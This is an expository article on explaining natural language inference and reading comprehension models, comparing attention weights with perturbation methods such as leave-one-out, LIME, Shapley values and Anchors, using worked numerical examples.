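# Explaining natural language inference and reading comprehension models by perturbing their input

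## The two tasks, attention, and what an explanation claims

A perturbation method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. A word gets a high score if deleting it lowers the model's confidence in its answer from, say, 90% to 40%, and a score near zero if deleting it changes nothing. The method only requires running the model again, so it works even on models whose internals nobody can inspect.

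Researchers have used input perturbation to explain models on two tasks that require relating one text to another. In natural language inference (NLI), the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in reading comprehension, it answers a question from a given text. For both tasks, researchers have also used a rival kind of explanation, which judges the importance of parts of the input by the model's attention weights. These are numbers inside the model that set how much one position in the text draws on the representation of another. Much of the research from 2016 to 2021 compared the two kinds of explanation, and which did better depended on the test.

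### Inference and reading comprehension

An NLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers the sample caption "Two dogs are running through a field". With this caption as the premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it cannot be true of the same scene. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true.

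The words "of the same scene" matter because "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if both sentences report the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by building their corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs, SNLI, out of photo captions. Even so, five people labelling the same pair agreed unanimously only 58% of the time. Captions also keep the language short and concrete, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second corpus, MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

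A reading comprehension example has a passage, a question and an answer. In the most common format, the answer is a span, meaning a run of words copied from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 such questions on Wikipedia articles. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

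Three other datasets come up often in the work on explanations:

- The CNN and Daily Mail cloze questions, from Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, are bullet-point summaries of news stories with one name blanked out for the model to fill in.
- bAbI, from Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, is a set of 20 artificial tasks built from tiny stories. John is in the playground, John picked up the football; where is the football?
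- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

A model trained on the Daily Mail can complete "helps you beat breast X" with "cancer" whatever the article contains. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time an example was loaded, so that the model had to use the article to find the answer. bAbI and HotpotQA record which sentences are needed for a correct answer. Researchers can compare an explanation with those sentences, although a model can still reach the right answer without relying on them.

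### Encoder, attention, classifier

*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a layout that many neural models for these tasks shared, with an encoder, an attention stage and a classifier. The encoder turns each word into a vector. The attention stage compares the words of one text with the words of the other and uses the results to mix their vectors. The classifier turns the output into a label or an answer.

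The decomposable attention model for NLI, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, is about as simple as this layout gets. Its encoder barely exists: each word has a fixed vector that does not depend on its neighbours, and the basic version has no information about word order at all. For word *i* of one sentence and word *j* of the other, a small network transforms both vectors and takes their dot product, which gives a raw score e(i, j). The softmax function turns the raw scores into attention weights:

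w(i, j) = exp(e(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(e(i, k))

Here *k* runs over all the words of the other sentence. The weights for word *i* are positive and add up to one, so one can rise only if others fall. The model uses them to average the other sentence's vectors into a single vector, which serves as a rough counterpart to word *i*. It then does the same for each word of the other sentence.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NLIZE*, illustrate attention with the premise "A boy ate an apple" and the hypothesis "Tom ate an apple", a neutral pair. With invented raw scores, and only the content words, the weights from hypothesis to premise might look like this:

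| | boy | ate | apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| ate | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| apple | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The top row comes from raw scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67.

People took such matrices for explanations because they look like word alignments, and "Tom" does line up with "boy". But the matrix doesn't show whether Tom and the boy match. The model determines that afterwards, when another network compares each word with its counterpart. The model then adds up the comparisons, and a last network produces the label. In an example that Parikh and colleagues use to motivate their design, aligning "Bob" with "Bob" supports entailment, while aligning "sunny" with "thunder and lightning" supports contradiction. Both alignments should get a high weight, so the weight doesn't indicate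 which label an alignment supports.

With 382,000 parameters, a tiny number even then, the basic model reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI and matched the best earlier result.

The counterpart for reading comprehension is BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. Its more elaborate encoder runs an LSTM, a network that carries a state along the text, over the passage and the question in both directions, so each word's vector contains information about the surrounding words. The attention stage then scores every passage word against every question word. In one direction, a softmax over the question words gives each passage word its own set of weights. In the other, BiDAF takes each passage word's highest score with any question word and applies a softmax over the passage, which gives a single weight per passage word.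 Further LSTM layers process the combined vectors, and the output stage gives each passage word a probability of being the first word of the answer and a probability of being the last. BiDAF chooses the span whose start and end probabilities have the largest product.

Seo and colleagues also tested how much the attention contributes to the model's accuracy by replacing the weights over question words with a plain average. The share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD's development set fell from 67.7% to 57.2%. The mechanism therefore matters to accuracy, but this result does not show that any particular weight accounts for any particular answer.

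Attention is harder to interpret in transformers, the family that includes BERT (released by Google in 2018) and today's large language models. They take both texts as one sequence, usually with a marker in between, and a word can draw on its own sentence and the marker as well as on the other text. (In models that generate text, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.) The layers are stacked, and each contains several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a premise and hypothesis totalling 30 tokens produce 144 matrices of 900 weights, or 129,600 numbers. Drawing a heat map from these requires choosing a head or a way of averaging, and different choices can give different maps. Depth adds another difficulty, because the vectors being mixed above the first layer are already mixtures.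 *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) similarly describes attention layers as providing "mixtures" of the effects of the input tokens.

### A what-if and a record of mixing

Explaining a prediction with a perturbation score means claiming that a particular change to the text would have changed the output by that amount. The claim is easy to check because the score comes from running the model on the changed text. What the score implies about the original text is less clear and depends on the edit. If "outdoors" is deleted from "There are animals outdoors", the remaining hypothesis still follows from the premise about the dogs, so a perfect model would keep its answer and the word would score about zero. If "outdoors" is replaced with "indoors", the same model should switch to contradiction, and both measurements are correct. Perturbation methods differ in which edits they make and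 how they combine the results. For example, leave-one-out removes one word at a time, LIME fits a simple model to many random deletions, and Shapley values average a word's effect over combinations of other words.

An attention weight, by contrast, describes part of the computation on the unchanged text. The 0.67 in the table means that, at this one step, "boy" had 67% of the weight in the average for "Tom". That is true by construction, but it is doubtful to infer from it that "boy" mattered most for the label.

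That step has two gaps besides the missing sign. First, as *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out for classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM, every vector is computed from the entire sequence, so the weight applies to a word in its context. In BiDAF, a high weight on "falls" could be a weight on information that the LSTM carried over from "gravity". The basic decomposable model avoids this problem because it computes each word vector independently of the neighbouring words. Second, both models also pass the unmixed word vectors to later stages, so a word that gets hardly any attention weight can still affect the answer.

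*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tests whether a model's prediction would have been different if its attention weights had been placed on other words. This experiment changes the model's internals but not the text, so its result can differ from that of deleting the same words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating two standards for a good explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

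One of the decomposable attention model's errors shows how a faithful explanation can differ from one that looks right to readers. The model predicted entailment for the premise "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open". Parikh and colleagues attribute the error to the model missing the one critical word that separates the sentences. If they are right, a faithful explanation would give high scores to the overlap ("woman", "her", "eyes") and almost none to "closes" and "open". Most readers would think that explanation was bad, because they would expect those two words to matter most. An explanation that highlighted them would look much better, but it would misdescribe the model and hide the useful finding that the model relies on shared words and misses opposites.

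Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) add in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that unfaithful explanations can conceal biases on which the predictions rest.

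An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, so measuring its helpfulness doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

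So a test of faithfulness has to use the model itself. A common test erases the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. This is reasonable, but erasing words is itself a perturbation, so the test favors explanations that were produced by deleting words. It also works best when each word contributes independently of the others, an assumption that fits NLI poorly because "closes" matters only in combination with "open".

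Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, which is more useful than asking whether attention is explanation.

### The same tasks in general language models

Few people now train a separate model for either task. For NLI, a general language model gets the premise, the hypothesis and the possible labels in its prompt and picks a label. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tried this with six Llama and Mistral models that had no instruction training. The models mostly did poorly until the prompt included at least one worked example. With several examples, the best of them reached 80 to 90% on some NLI datasets. The researchers also checked 40 of the largest model's "errors"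 on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's label. These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. HotpotQA is also still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of its questions to test systems in which a language model answers from retrieved text.

High accuracy does not remove the need for explanations, because the source of an answer can matter as much as its correctness. A user who asks a model for the notice period in a contract wants the figure from that contract, but a model trained on many contracts can produce a likely figure without it. Hermann and colleagues could scramble the names in their news stories to rule this out, but users can't do that to a contract they need to use. They can instead remove the notice clause and ask again. If the answer stays the same, either another passage also supports it or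 it never depended on the contract.

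## How removing or replacing words gives importance scores

Leave-one-out, the simplest perturbation method, deletes one part of the input at a time and scores it by how much the model's output changes. With a contract, for example, this could mean deleting each clause in turn and asking for the notice period again. If the contract states the period twice, deleting either statement may not change the answer, so both can get low scores. LIME, Shapley values and Anchors run the model on texts with several parts missing or replaced at once, which can reveal such repetition but usually takes many more runs.

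Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores. The options for each choice can be combined freely. Most of the mathematics concerns the scores, but for NLI and reading comprehension, choosing how to remove input and which output to measure needs at least as much thought, because the input consists of two texts and the output can be a span of words.

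### Leave-one-out

Write N for the set of all parts of a text, which may be words, sentences or passages, and v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in S remain. The output is usually the probability of the answer that the model gave on the intact text. The leave-one-out score of part *i* is

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance by removing it and rerunning the model. A sentence of *n* words takes *n* runs, plus one on the intact sentence. Feng and colleagues considered this too slow for long sentences, so they estimated the scores from the model's gradients. This gives all *n* estimates with one forward and one backward pass, but requires access to the model's internals. In their experiments, the estimates picked the same words for removal as the full set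 of runs.

An earlier version comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They measured the relative change in the loss L = −log p, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. With the sign that their reported scores have, the formula is

score(i) = (L without i − L) / L

Dividing by L inflates the scores of confident predictions. Deleting a word scores 5.6 if it lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.5, but 68 if it lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.5, which is only a slightly bigger drop. On film reviews, "masterpiece" had an average score of 104 for a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 for an older, less accurate recurrent network. Li and colleagues took such gaps as a sign that LSTMs are more sensitive to positive and negative words, but higher confidence alone would also widen the gaps.

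Scores can also be negative. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a positive film review containing the phrase "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Deleting the word made the correct label much more likely, so the score indicated that the word was causing the model's difficulty.

Two example contracts show where leave-one-out goes wrong. The repeating contract gives a notice period of three months in a clause and again in a summary. In the split contract, one sentence gives grade 7 staff three months' notice and everyone else one month, and another puts the employee at grade 7. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "three months" after deleting one or both sentences.

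| Sentences kept | Repeating contract | Split contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only one of them | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the repeating contract, each sentence gets a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Both zeros are correct, since deleting either sentence alone changes nothing. But a model that ignored the contract and always gave "three months" a probability of 0.9 would produce the same two zeros. In the split contract, each sentence gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These scores add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 drop in probability from deleting both sentences.

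Deleting sentences in pairs would reveal the repetition, but with 20 sentences that takes 190 more runs, and it would still fail if the contract stated the period three times. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label. Trying every set is infeasible for long texts, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the deletions, rewarding it more for changing the label with fewer deletions. In the repeating contract the smallest such set contains both sentences, while in the split contract deleting either sentence is enough.

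### LIME

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what its standard code for text did at the time:

1. Count the distinct words in the text, *d*. Draw a number *s* between 1 and *d*, with equal chances, and delete *s* randomly chosen words.
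2. Run the model on what is left and record the output.
3. Give the result a weight that falls as the share of deleted words rises.
4. After 5,000 such samples, fit a linear model to them. Each word's coefficient is its score.

The linear model is a surrogate for the real one. It has the form g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if word *i* is still there and 0 if not. The fit chooses the coefficients that minimize

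Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the real model's output on the shortened text. The sum runs over all samples, and the weight is

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25 by default

The code also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples. For a text of ten distinct words, a sample's weight is 0.98 with one word missing, 0.50 with five missing and 0.02 with nine missing. The samples range far from the original text, even though the "L" in LIME stands for "local". Every value of *s* is equally likely, so a ten-word text loses 5.5 words on average.

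Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by selecting a limited number of words and fitting coefficients only for those. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

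LIME's scores for the two contracts depend on the weights. If the four possible versions of the repeating contract have equal weight, the average output is 0.9 with a given sentence and 0.5 without it, so the sentence's coefficient is 0.4. In the split contract the averages are 0.5 and 0.1, and the coefficient is again 0.4. The linear model fits poorly in both cases, missing each of the four outputs by 0.2, and it predicts a "probability" of 1.1 for the intact repeating contract. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful where the real model is highly non-linear, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how well it fits.

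With LIME's default weights, the same four versions give a very different result. The intact contract has a weight of 1, a contract missing one of the two sentences has 0.50, and a contract missing both has 0.0003. The version missing both would reveal the repetition, but its weight is so small that it barely affects the fit. Each sentence gets a coefficient of about 0 in the repeating contract and about 0.8 in the split one, almost exactly its leave-one-out score. So fitting a line to many deletions doesn't by itself solve the problem of repeated facts.

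Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, the setting that controls how fast the weights fall. In one document, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They did prove that LIME gives sensible results on simple models, giving large coefficients to the words a small decision tree relies on and approximately recovering each word's contribution to a linear model. Neither kind of model has to compare two texts the way NLI requires.

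### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, which is how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who contribute in combination. For explanations, the players are parts of the text and the payoff is the model's output. With *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain *i*, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also give the formula as a procedure, which is easier to picture. Start from an empty text, add the parts back one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when part *i* arrives. The average of that change over all orders is the Shapley value.

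Each contract's two sentences can be added in only two orders. In the repeating contract, whichever sentence is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each sentence averages 0.4. In the split contract, the first sentence added has no effect and the second raises the probability by 0.8, so each also averages 0.4. These scores add up to the total effect of 0.8, and they would be zero for a model that ignored the contract. But they are the same for both contracts, so a reader can't tell from them whether one sentence would have been enough. Leave-one-out distinguishes the contracts, giving each sentence a score of 0 in the repeating contract and 0.8 in the split one, so using both methods is more informative than using either alone.

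An exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of parts. For the eight-word hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", that is 256 runs, far fewer than LIME's default. For 20 words it is about a million, and for a whole passage it is feasible only if the parts are sentences. Researchers usually average over a random sample of orders instead. Each order takes *n* − 1 new runs, because all orders share the empty and the complete text. A hundred orders of 20 words therefore take 1,902 runs, including those two.

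Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a version in which v(S) is the output that one would expect from the model knowing only the parts in S. People also use the name for the programs that approximate these values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model just as LIME does, but with weights under which the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every combination. For a version that keeps *k* of the *n* parts, the weight is

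π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *n*. The weight is infinite for the complete and the empty text, which forces the fitted line to pass through both outputs exactly. With ten words, a version that has lost one word gets a weight of 0.1, and so does a version that has lost nine. A version that has lost five gets 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily from the intact text to the empty one, so LIME almost ignores the nearly empty versions that Kernel SHAP counts as heavily as the nearly complete ones. Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

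### Anchors

An anchor is a set of words that is enough to keep the model's label the same when the rest of the text changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of the review "This movie is not bad", which a model labels positive. LIME gives "not" a positive score in this review, so a reader might expect "not" to make other reviews more positive too, even those containing "not good". The anchor is "not" and "bad" together. The model almost always predicts a positive review when both words are present, and the anchor does not apply when either is missing.

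Two quantities define how good a candidate set A is:

- Precision is the share of perturbed texts containing A on which the model gives its original label.
- Coverage is the share of all perturbed texts that contain A.

The algorithm looks for the set with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least a threshold τ, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. To perturb a text, they replace the words outside A with random words of the same part of speech, and prefer words with similar meanings.

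The search starts from an empty set and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision by running the model on random samples and spends most runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart, so the number of runs varies from text to text. Confirming even a perfect anchor with 95% confidence takes about 59 runs, because a set with a precision just below 0.95 would pass 59 checks in a row about 5% of the time. The search also has to compare many candidates before that. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the method's published code differs from its paper. By default, the code looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, and it perturbs texts differently.

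Anchors, unlike Shapley values, differ between the two contracts. Suppose the perturbations delete each sentence outside the anchor half the time, and the model switches to another answer when the probability of "three months" falls to 0.1. Either sentence alone then has a precision of 1 in the repeating contract but only 0.5 in the split contract, so the anchor for the split contract must contain both. But for the repeating contract the algorithm returns only one of the two sentences, and a reader could easily conclude that the other was irrelevant.

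Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning, who had to predict a model's answers to new questions about a picture. On one picture, students who had seen one anchor explanation were right in 93% of their predictions, against 57.5% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. The students could also decline to predict, and those with anchors made predictions for only 32% of the questions, compared with 72% for those with LIME. The students with anchors were better at recognizing when they couldn't predict the model's answer, which is useful, but their low prediction rate also shows how little of the model's behavior a single anchor describes. An anchor can become nearly as long as the input when a prediction is close to a decision boundary. The algorithm needed nine of a person's twelve attributes to explain one borderline prediction of that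 person's income.

The methods differ enormously in the number of runs they need:

| Method | Model runs for *n* parts | For 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 |
| LIME | chosen by the user, 5,000 by default | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley values, *m* sampled orders | m(n − 1) + 2 | 1,902 with 100 orders |
| Anchors | varies with the text | no fixed number |

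*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) timed LIME and Anchors on a small LSTM model for NLI. On a single processor thread, LIME took 64 seconds per sentence pair, Anchors took 10 seconds, and reading the model's attention weights took 0.01 seconds. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes speeding up Anchors by reusing rules from earlier explanations. Long prompts to large language models need methods that use even less compute.

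### Two texts to change

LIME and Anchors were designed for a single input text, but NLI has two. Thorne and colleagues ran each method twice for every pair, first changing only the premise and then only the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues changed only the hypothesis. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) scored a reading comprehension question and its passage together, as the single sequence that a transformer receives.

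Importance scores depend on whether a run changes one sentence or both. Take the premise "A woman closes her eyes" and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open", and suppose that a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 when both "closes" and "open" are present, and 0.1 otherwise. If a run changes only the premise, "open" is always present, so "closes" gets a Shapley value of 0.8. Likewise, "open" gets 0.8 if a run changes only the hypothesis. Changing both sentences together gives each word 0.4. The scores from separate runs correctly measure what a word contributes given the other sentence, but they don't add up to the total effect, and using them to rank premise words against hypothesis words is risky.

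LIME's standard text code deletes all occurrences of a word at once. If it perturbs the premise and hypothesis jointly, as one text, it removes a shared word such as "woman" from both or from neither, so it never tests what happens when the word is in only one of them. That test would be especially useful for a model that relies on words shared by the two sentences.

Single words may also be the wrong unit. Thorne and colleagues conclude that an explanation of entailment should work through comparisons between pairs of words, such as synonyms, and Ye and colleagues make a similar case for reading comprehension, where the model has to connect a question to a passage. A simple score for a pair is the part of its effect that the two words don't have separately:

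interaction(i, j) = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

Here the rest of the text stays in place. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for "closes" and "open", and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 for the two sentences of the repeating contract. A positive score means that the prediction depends on having both parts, and a negative score means that the parts duplicate each other. Scoring pairs makes the explanation longer, since a premise of 15 words and a hypothesis of 8 form 120 pairs.

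In reading comprehension, changing the question rather than the passage shows whether the model uses the whole question. For one picture, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the anchor for the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" was the word "What". The model answered "dog" both to that question and to the nonsensical "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Changing the passage shows where the answer comes from, but some models can only copy their answer from the text. If "gravity" is deleted from the passage about precipitation, such a model can no longer answer "gravity", however it found the answer. The word therefore gets the highest possible score regardless of the model's reasoning. Feng and colleagues changed only the question and so avoided this problem. Another way to avoid it is to keep the answer's words in the passage and score only the rest. Yes-or-no questions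 don't have this problem.

### Which output to measure

For NLI, the obvious output to measure is the probability of the predicted label, which Feng and colleagues used. Li and colleagues, working on other tasks, used the probability of the correct label. The two differ whenever the model is wrong. If it predicts entailment for a contradiction, scores for entailment show what led it to the error, and scores for contradiction show what would have helped it avoid the error. With three labels, it can also matter which label gains probability when the predicted label loses it. Deleting a word may turn entailment into neutral, and replacing the same word may turn it into contradiction, yet both can lower the probability of entailment by the same amount. LIME handles this by explaining each label separately.

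Anchors measures only whether the predicted label changes. A fall in that label's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 makes no difference, because it is still the most probable label.

In reading comprehension, the probability of an exact answer span can drop sharply even when the model's new answer means the same thing. For example, a passage cited by Feng and colleagues says that Tesla used an investor's money "to fund his Colorado Springs experiments". A perturbation might change the model's answer from "Colorado Springs experiments" to "his Colorado Springs experiments", which would sharply lower the probability of the original span. Feng and colleagues required exactly the same span when they checked whether an answer had stayed the same. Adding up the probabilities of all spans that overlap the original would allow for small differences, but it would also count answers that include much more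 text.

### Deleting, masking or substituting

Deleting a word is easy, but it shifts the position of every later word. Replacing the word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word, or setting its vector to zero keeps the positions unchanged. All three methods can produce input unlike anything in the model's training data. Ye and colleagues point out that a question with some of its words masked often makes no sense, so it is unclear what a good model should do with it.

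Substitution, as in Anchors, keeps the sentence closer to normal language than deletion does, but it can add information. Replacing "dogs" with "cats" in a premise removes the support for "There are dogs outdoors" and also gives a reason to reject it. Choosing words with similar vectors doesn't prevent this, because opposites such as "open" and "closed" tend to occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors. Thorne and colleagues compared LIME, which deletes words, with Anchors, which replaces them, so a difference between the results could come from either the algorithm or the type of edit.

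### What the Shapley axioms settle

Shapley values have an argument in their favor that LIME and leave-one-out lack. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes a proof that no other way of assigning scores satisfies these four conditions, or axioms, together:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(nothing), the difference between the output on the full text and on the empty one.
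- **Anonymity**, which many authors call symmetry: names and order don't matter, so two parts with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a part that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the output is the sum of two functions, each part's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Leave-one-out satisfies all of these conditions except efficiency, which it violates in both contracts. Lundberg and Lee used a different set of conditions that leads to the same formula. The most distinctive of their conditions is consistency, which requires that a part's score not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They argued that symmetry was redundant in their setting, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the theorem with a form of symmetry as an explicit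 condition.

Someone can accept the proof and still doubt that the axioms describe a good explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that linearity is natural for models that add up separate effects but not very helpful for others. In its example, a model multiplies independent inputs whose averages are zero, and every input gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5, even though adding 1 to the smaller input would raise the product by 10 and adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1. NLI models also combine words in ways that don't simply add up, as "closes" and "open" show.

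A more basic limit is that someone has to define v before the axioms can apply. Both uniqueness theorems for SHAP assume a fixed rule for turning a set of remaining parts into an input for the model. In "There are animals outdoors", the last word could get a Shapley value of zero under deletion and a large one under replacement with "indoors", and both values would satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the different versions of Shapley values in use give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

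Researchers also disagree on the best rule for filling the gaps. Covert and colleagues argue for using values that are likely given the parts that remain, which they consider the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. In one of their examples, the output is the square of *y*, regardless of *x*. But *x* is 5 only when *y* is 5, so knowing *x* reveals *y*, and the two inputs get equal scores of 11.25.

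The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower by checking only whether the passage contains "Paris", and gives its answer a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. With plain deletion, "Paris" gets a Shapley value of 0.8 and "Eiffel" gets 0. If we instead fill each gap with a likely word, "Paris" is the most likely replacement as long as "Eiffel" is still there. Either word alone is then enough to bring the probability back to about 0.9, so each gets about 0.4. The deletion scores are better for finding out which words the model uses, but there is a reason to prefer the replacement scores for finding out which words carry the information behind the answer.

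## Interactive inspection of single predictions

When an NLI model gets a sentence pair wrong, its developers often skip importance scores and experiment. They change a word, rerun the model, print the attention weights and try something else. Liu and colleagues worked with two NLP researchers for about seven months and built NLIZE (pronounced "analyze") to replace the scripts such experiments usually require with one interactive display. A second system from 2018 by Liu and colleagues, a Python library for building such displays, added reading comprehension.

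NLIZE runs the decomposable attention model on about 10,000 development pairs from SNLI. A user can change the sentences, the attention weights or the predicted label, and see how the rest of the model changes. The display plots the three label probabilities as a point in a triangle with one label at each corner. A confident prediction is close to a corner, and a prediction split evenly between neutral and entailment is on the boundary between those two labels.

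### Changing the words

Users can type any sentence they like, but NLIZE also generates perturbations automatically. It replaces nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, changing one word in one of the two sentences each time. The stability of a prediction is then

stability = (perturbed pairs that keep the original label) / (all perturbed pairs)

If 80 of 100 perturbed pairs keep the label, the stability is 0.8. Liu and colleagues warn that this ratio is probably unreliable with fewer than ten perturbed pairs. With five pairs, one changed label lowers it by 0.2.

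Many of the least stable predictions were already close to a decision boundary, so a small perturbation was enough to change the label. Stability also differed greatly between entailment and the other two labels, which may partly be due to how entailment is defined. For example, "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit". Replacing "kid" with the supposed synonym "toddler" breaks the entailment, because the boy might be ten. A model that then switches to neutral is right, but the ratio counts the switch as instability.

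Liu and colleagues had doubts about the synonyms because WordNet defines synonyms broadly, some of the perturbed sentences contained obscure words or usages, and NLIZE could not check whether a sentence was still valid English. The library therefore offers a second method, which uses Google's translation service to translate a sentence into several other languages and back into English. This can rephrase the whole sentence, but it preserves the meaning only if the translations are good.

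Later studies checked their paraphrases more carefully and still found unstable labels. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used a language model to rephrase the hypotheses of pairs that an NLI model had labelled correctly. They kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model predicted that it and the original entailed each other, and annotators judged 99% of a sample equivalent to the originals. Across six models trained on MNLI, at least one of five paraphrases changed the label for an average of 12.9% of MNLI pairs and 23.7% of pairs from other datasets. This measure is stricter than NLIZE's, since a pair that keeps its label under four of five paraphrases has a stability of 0.8 in NLIZE but counts as a failure here.

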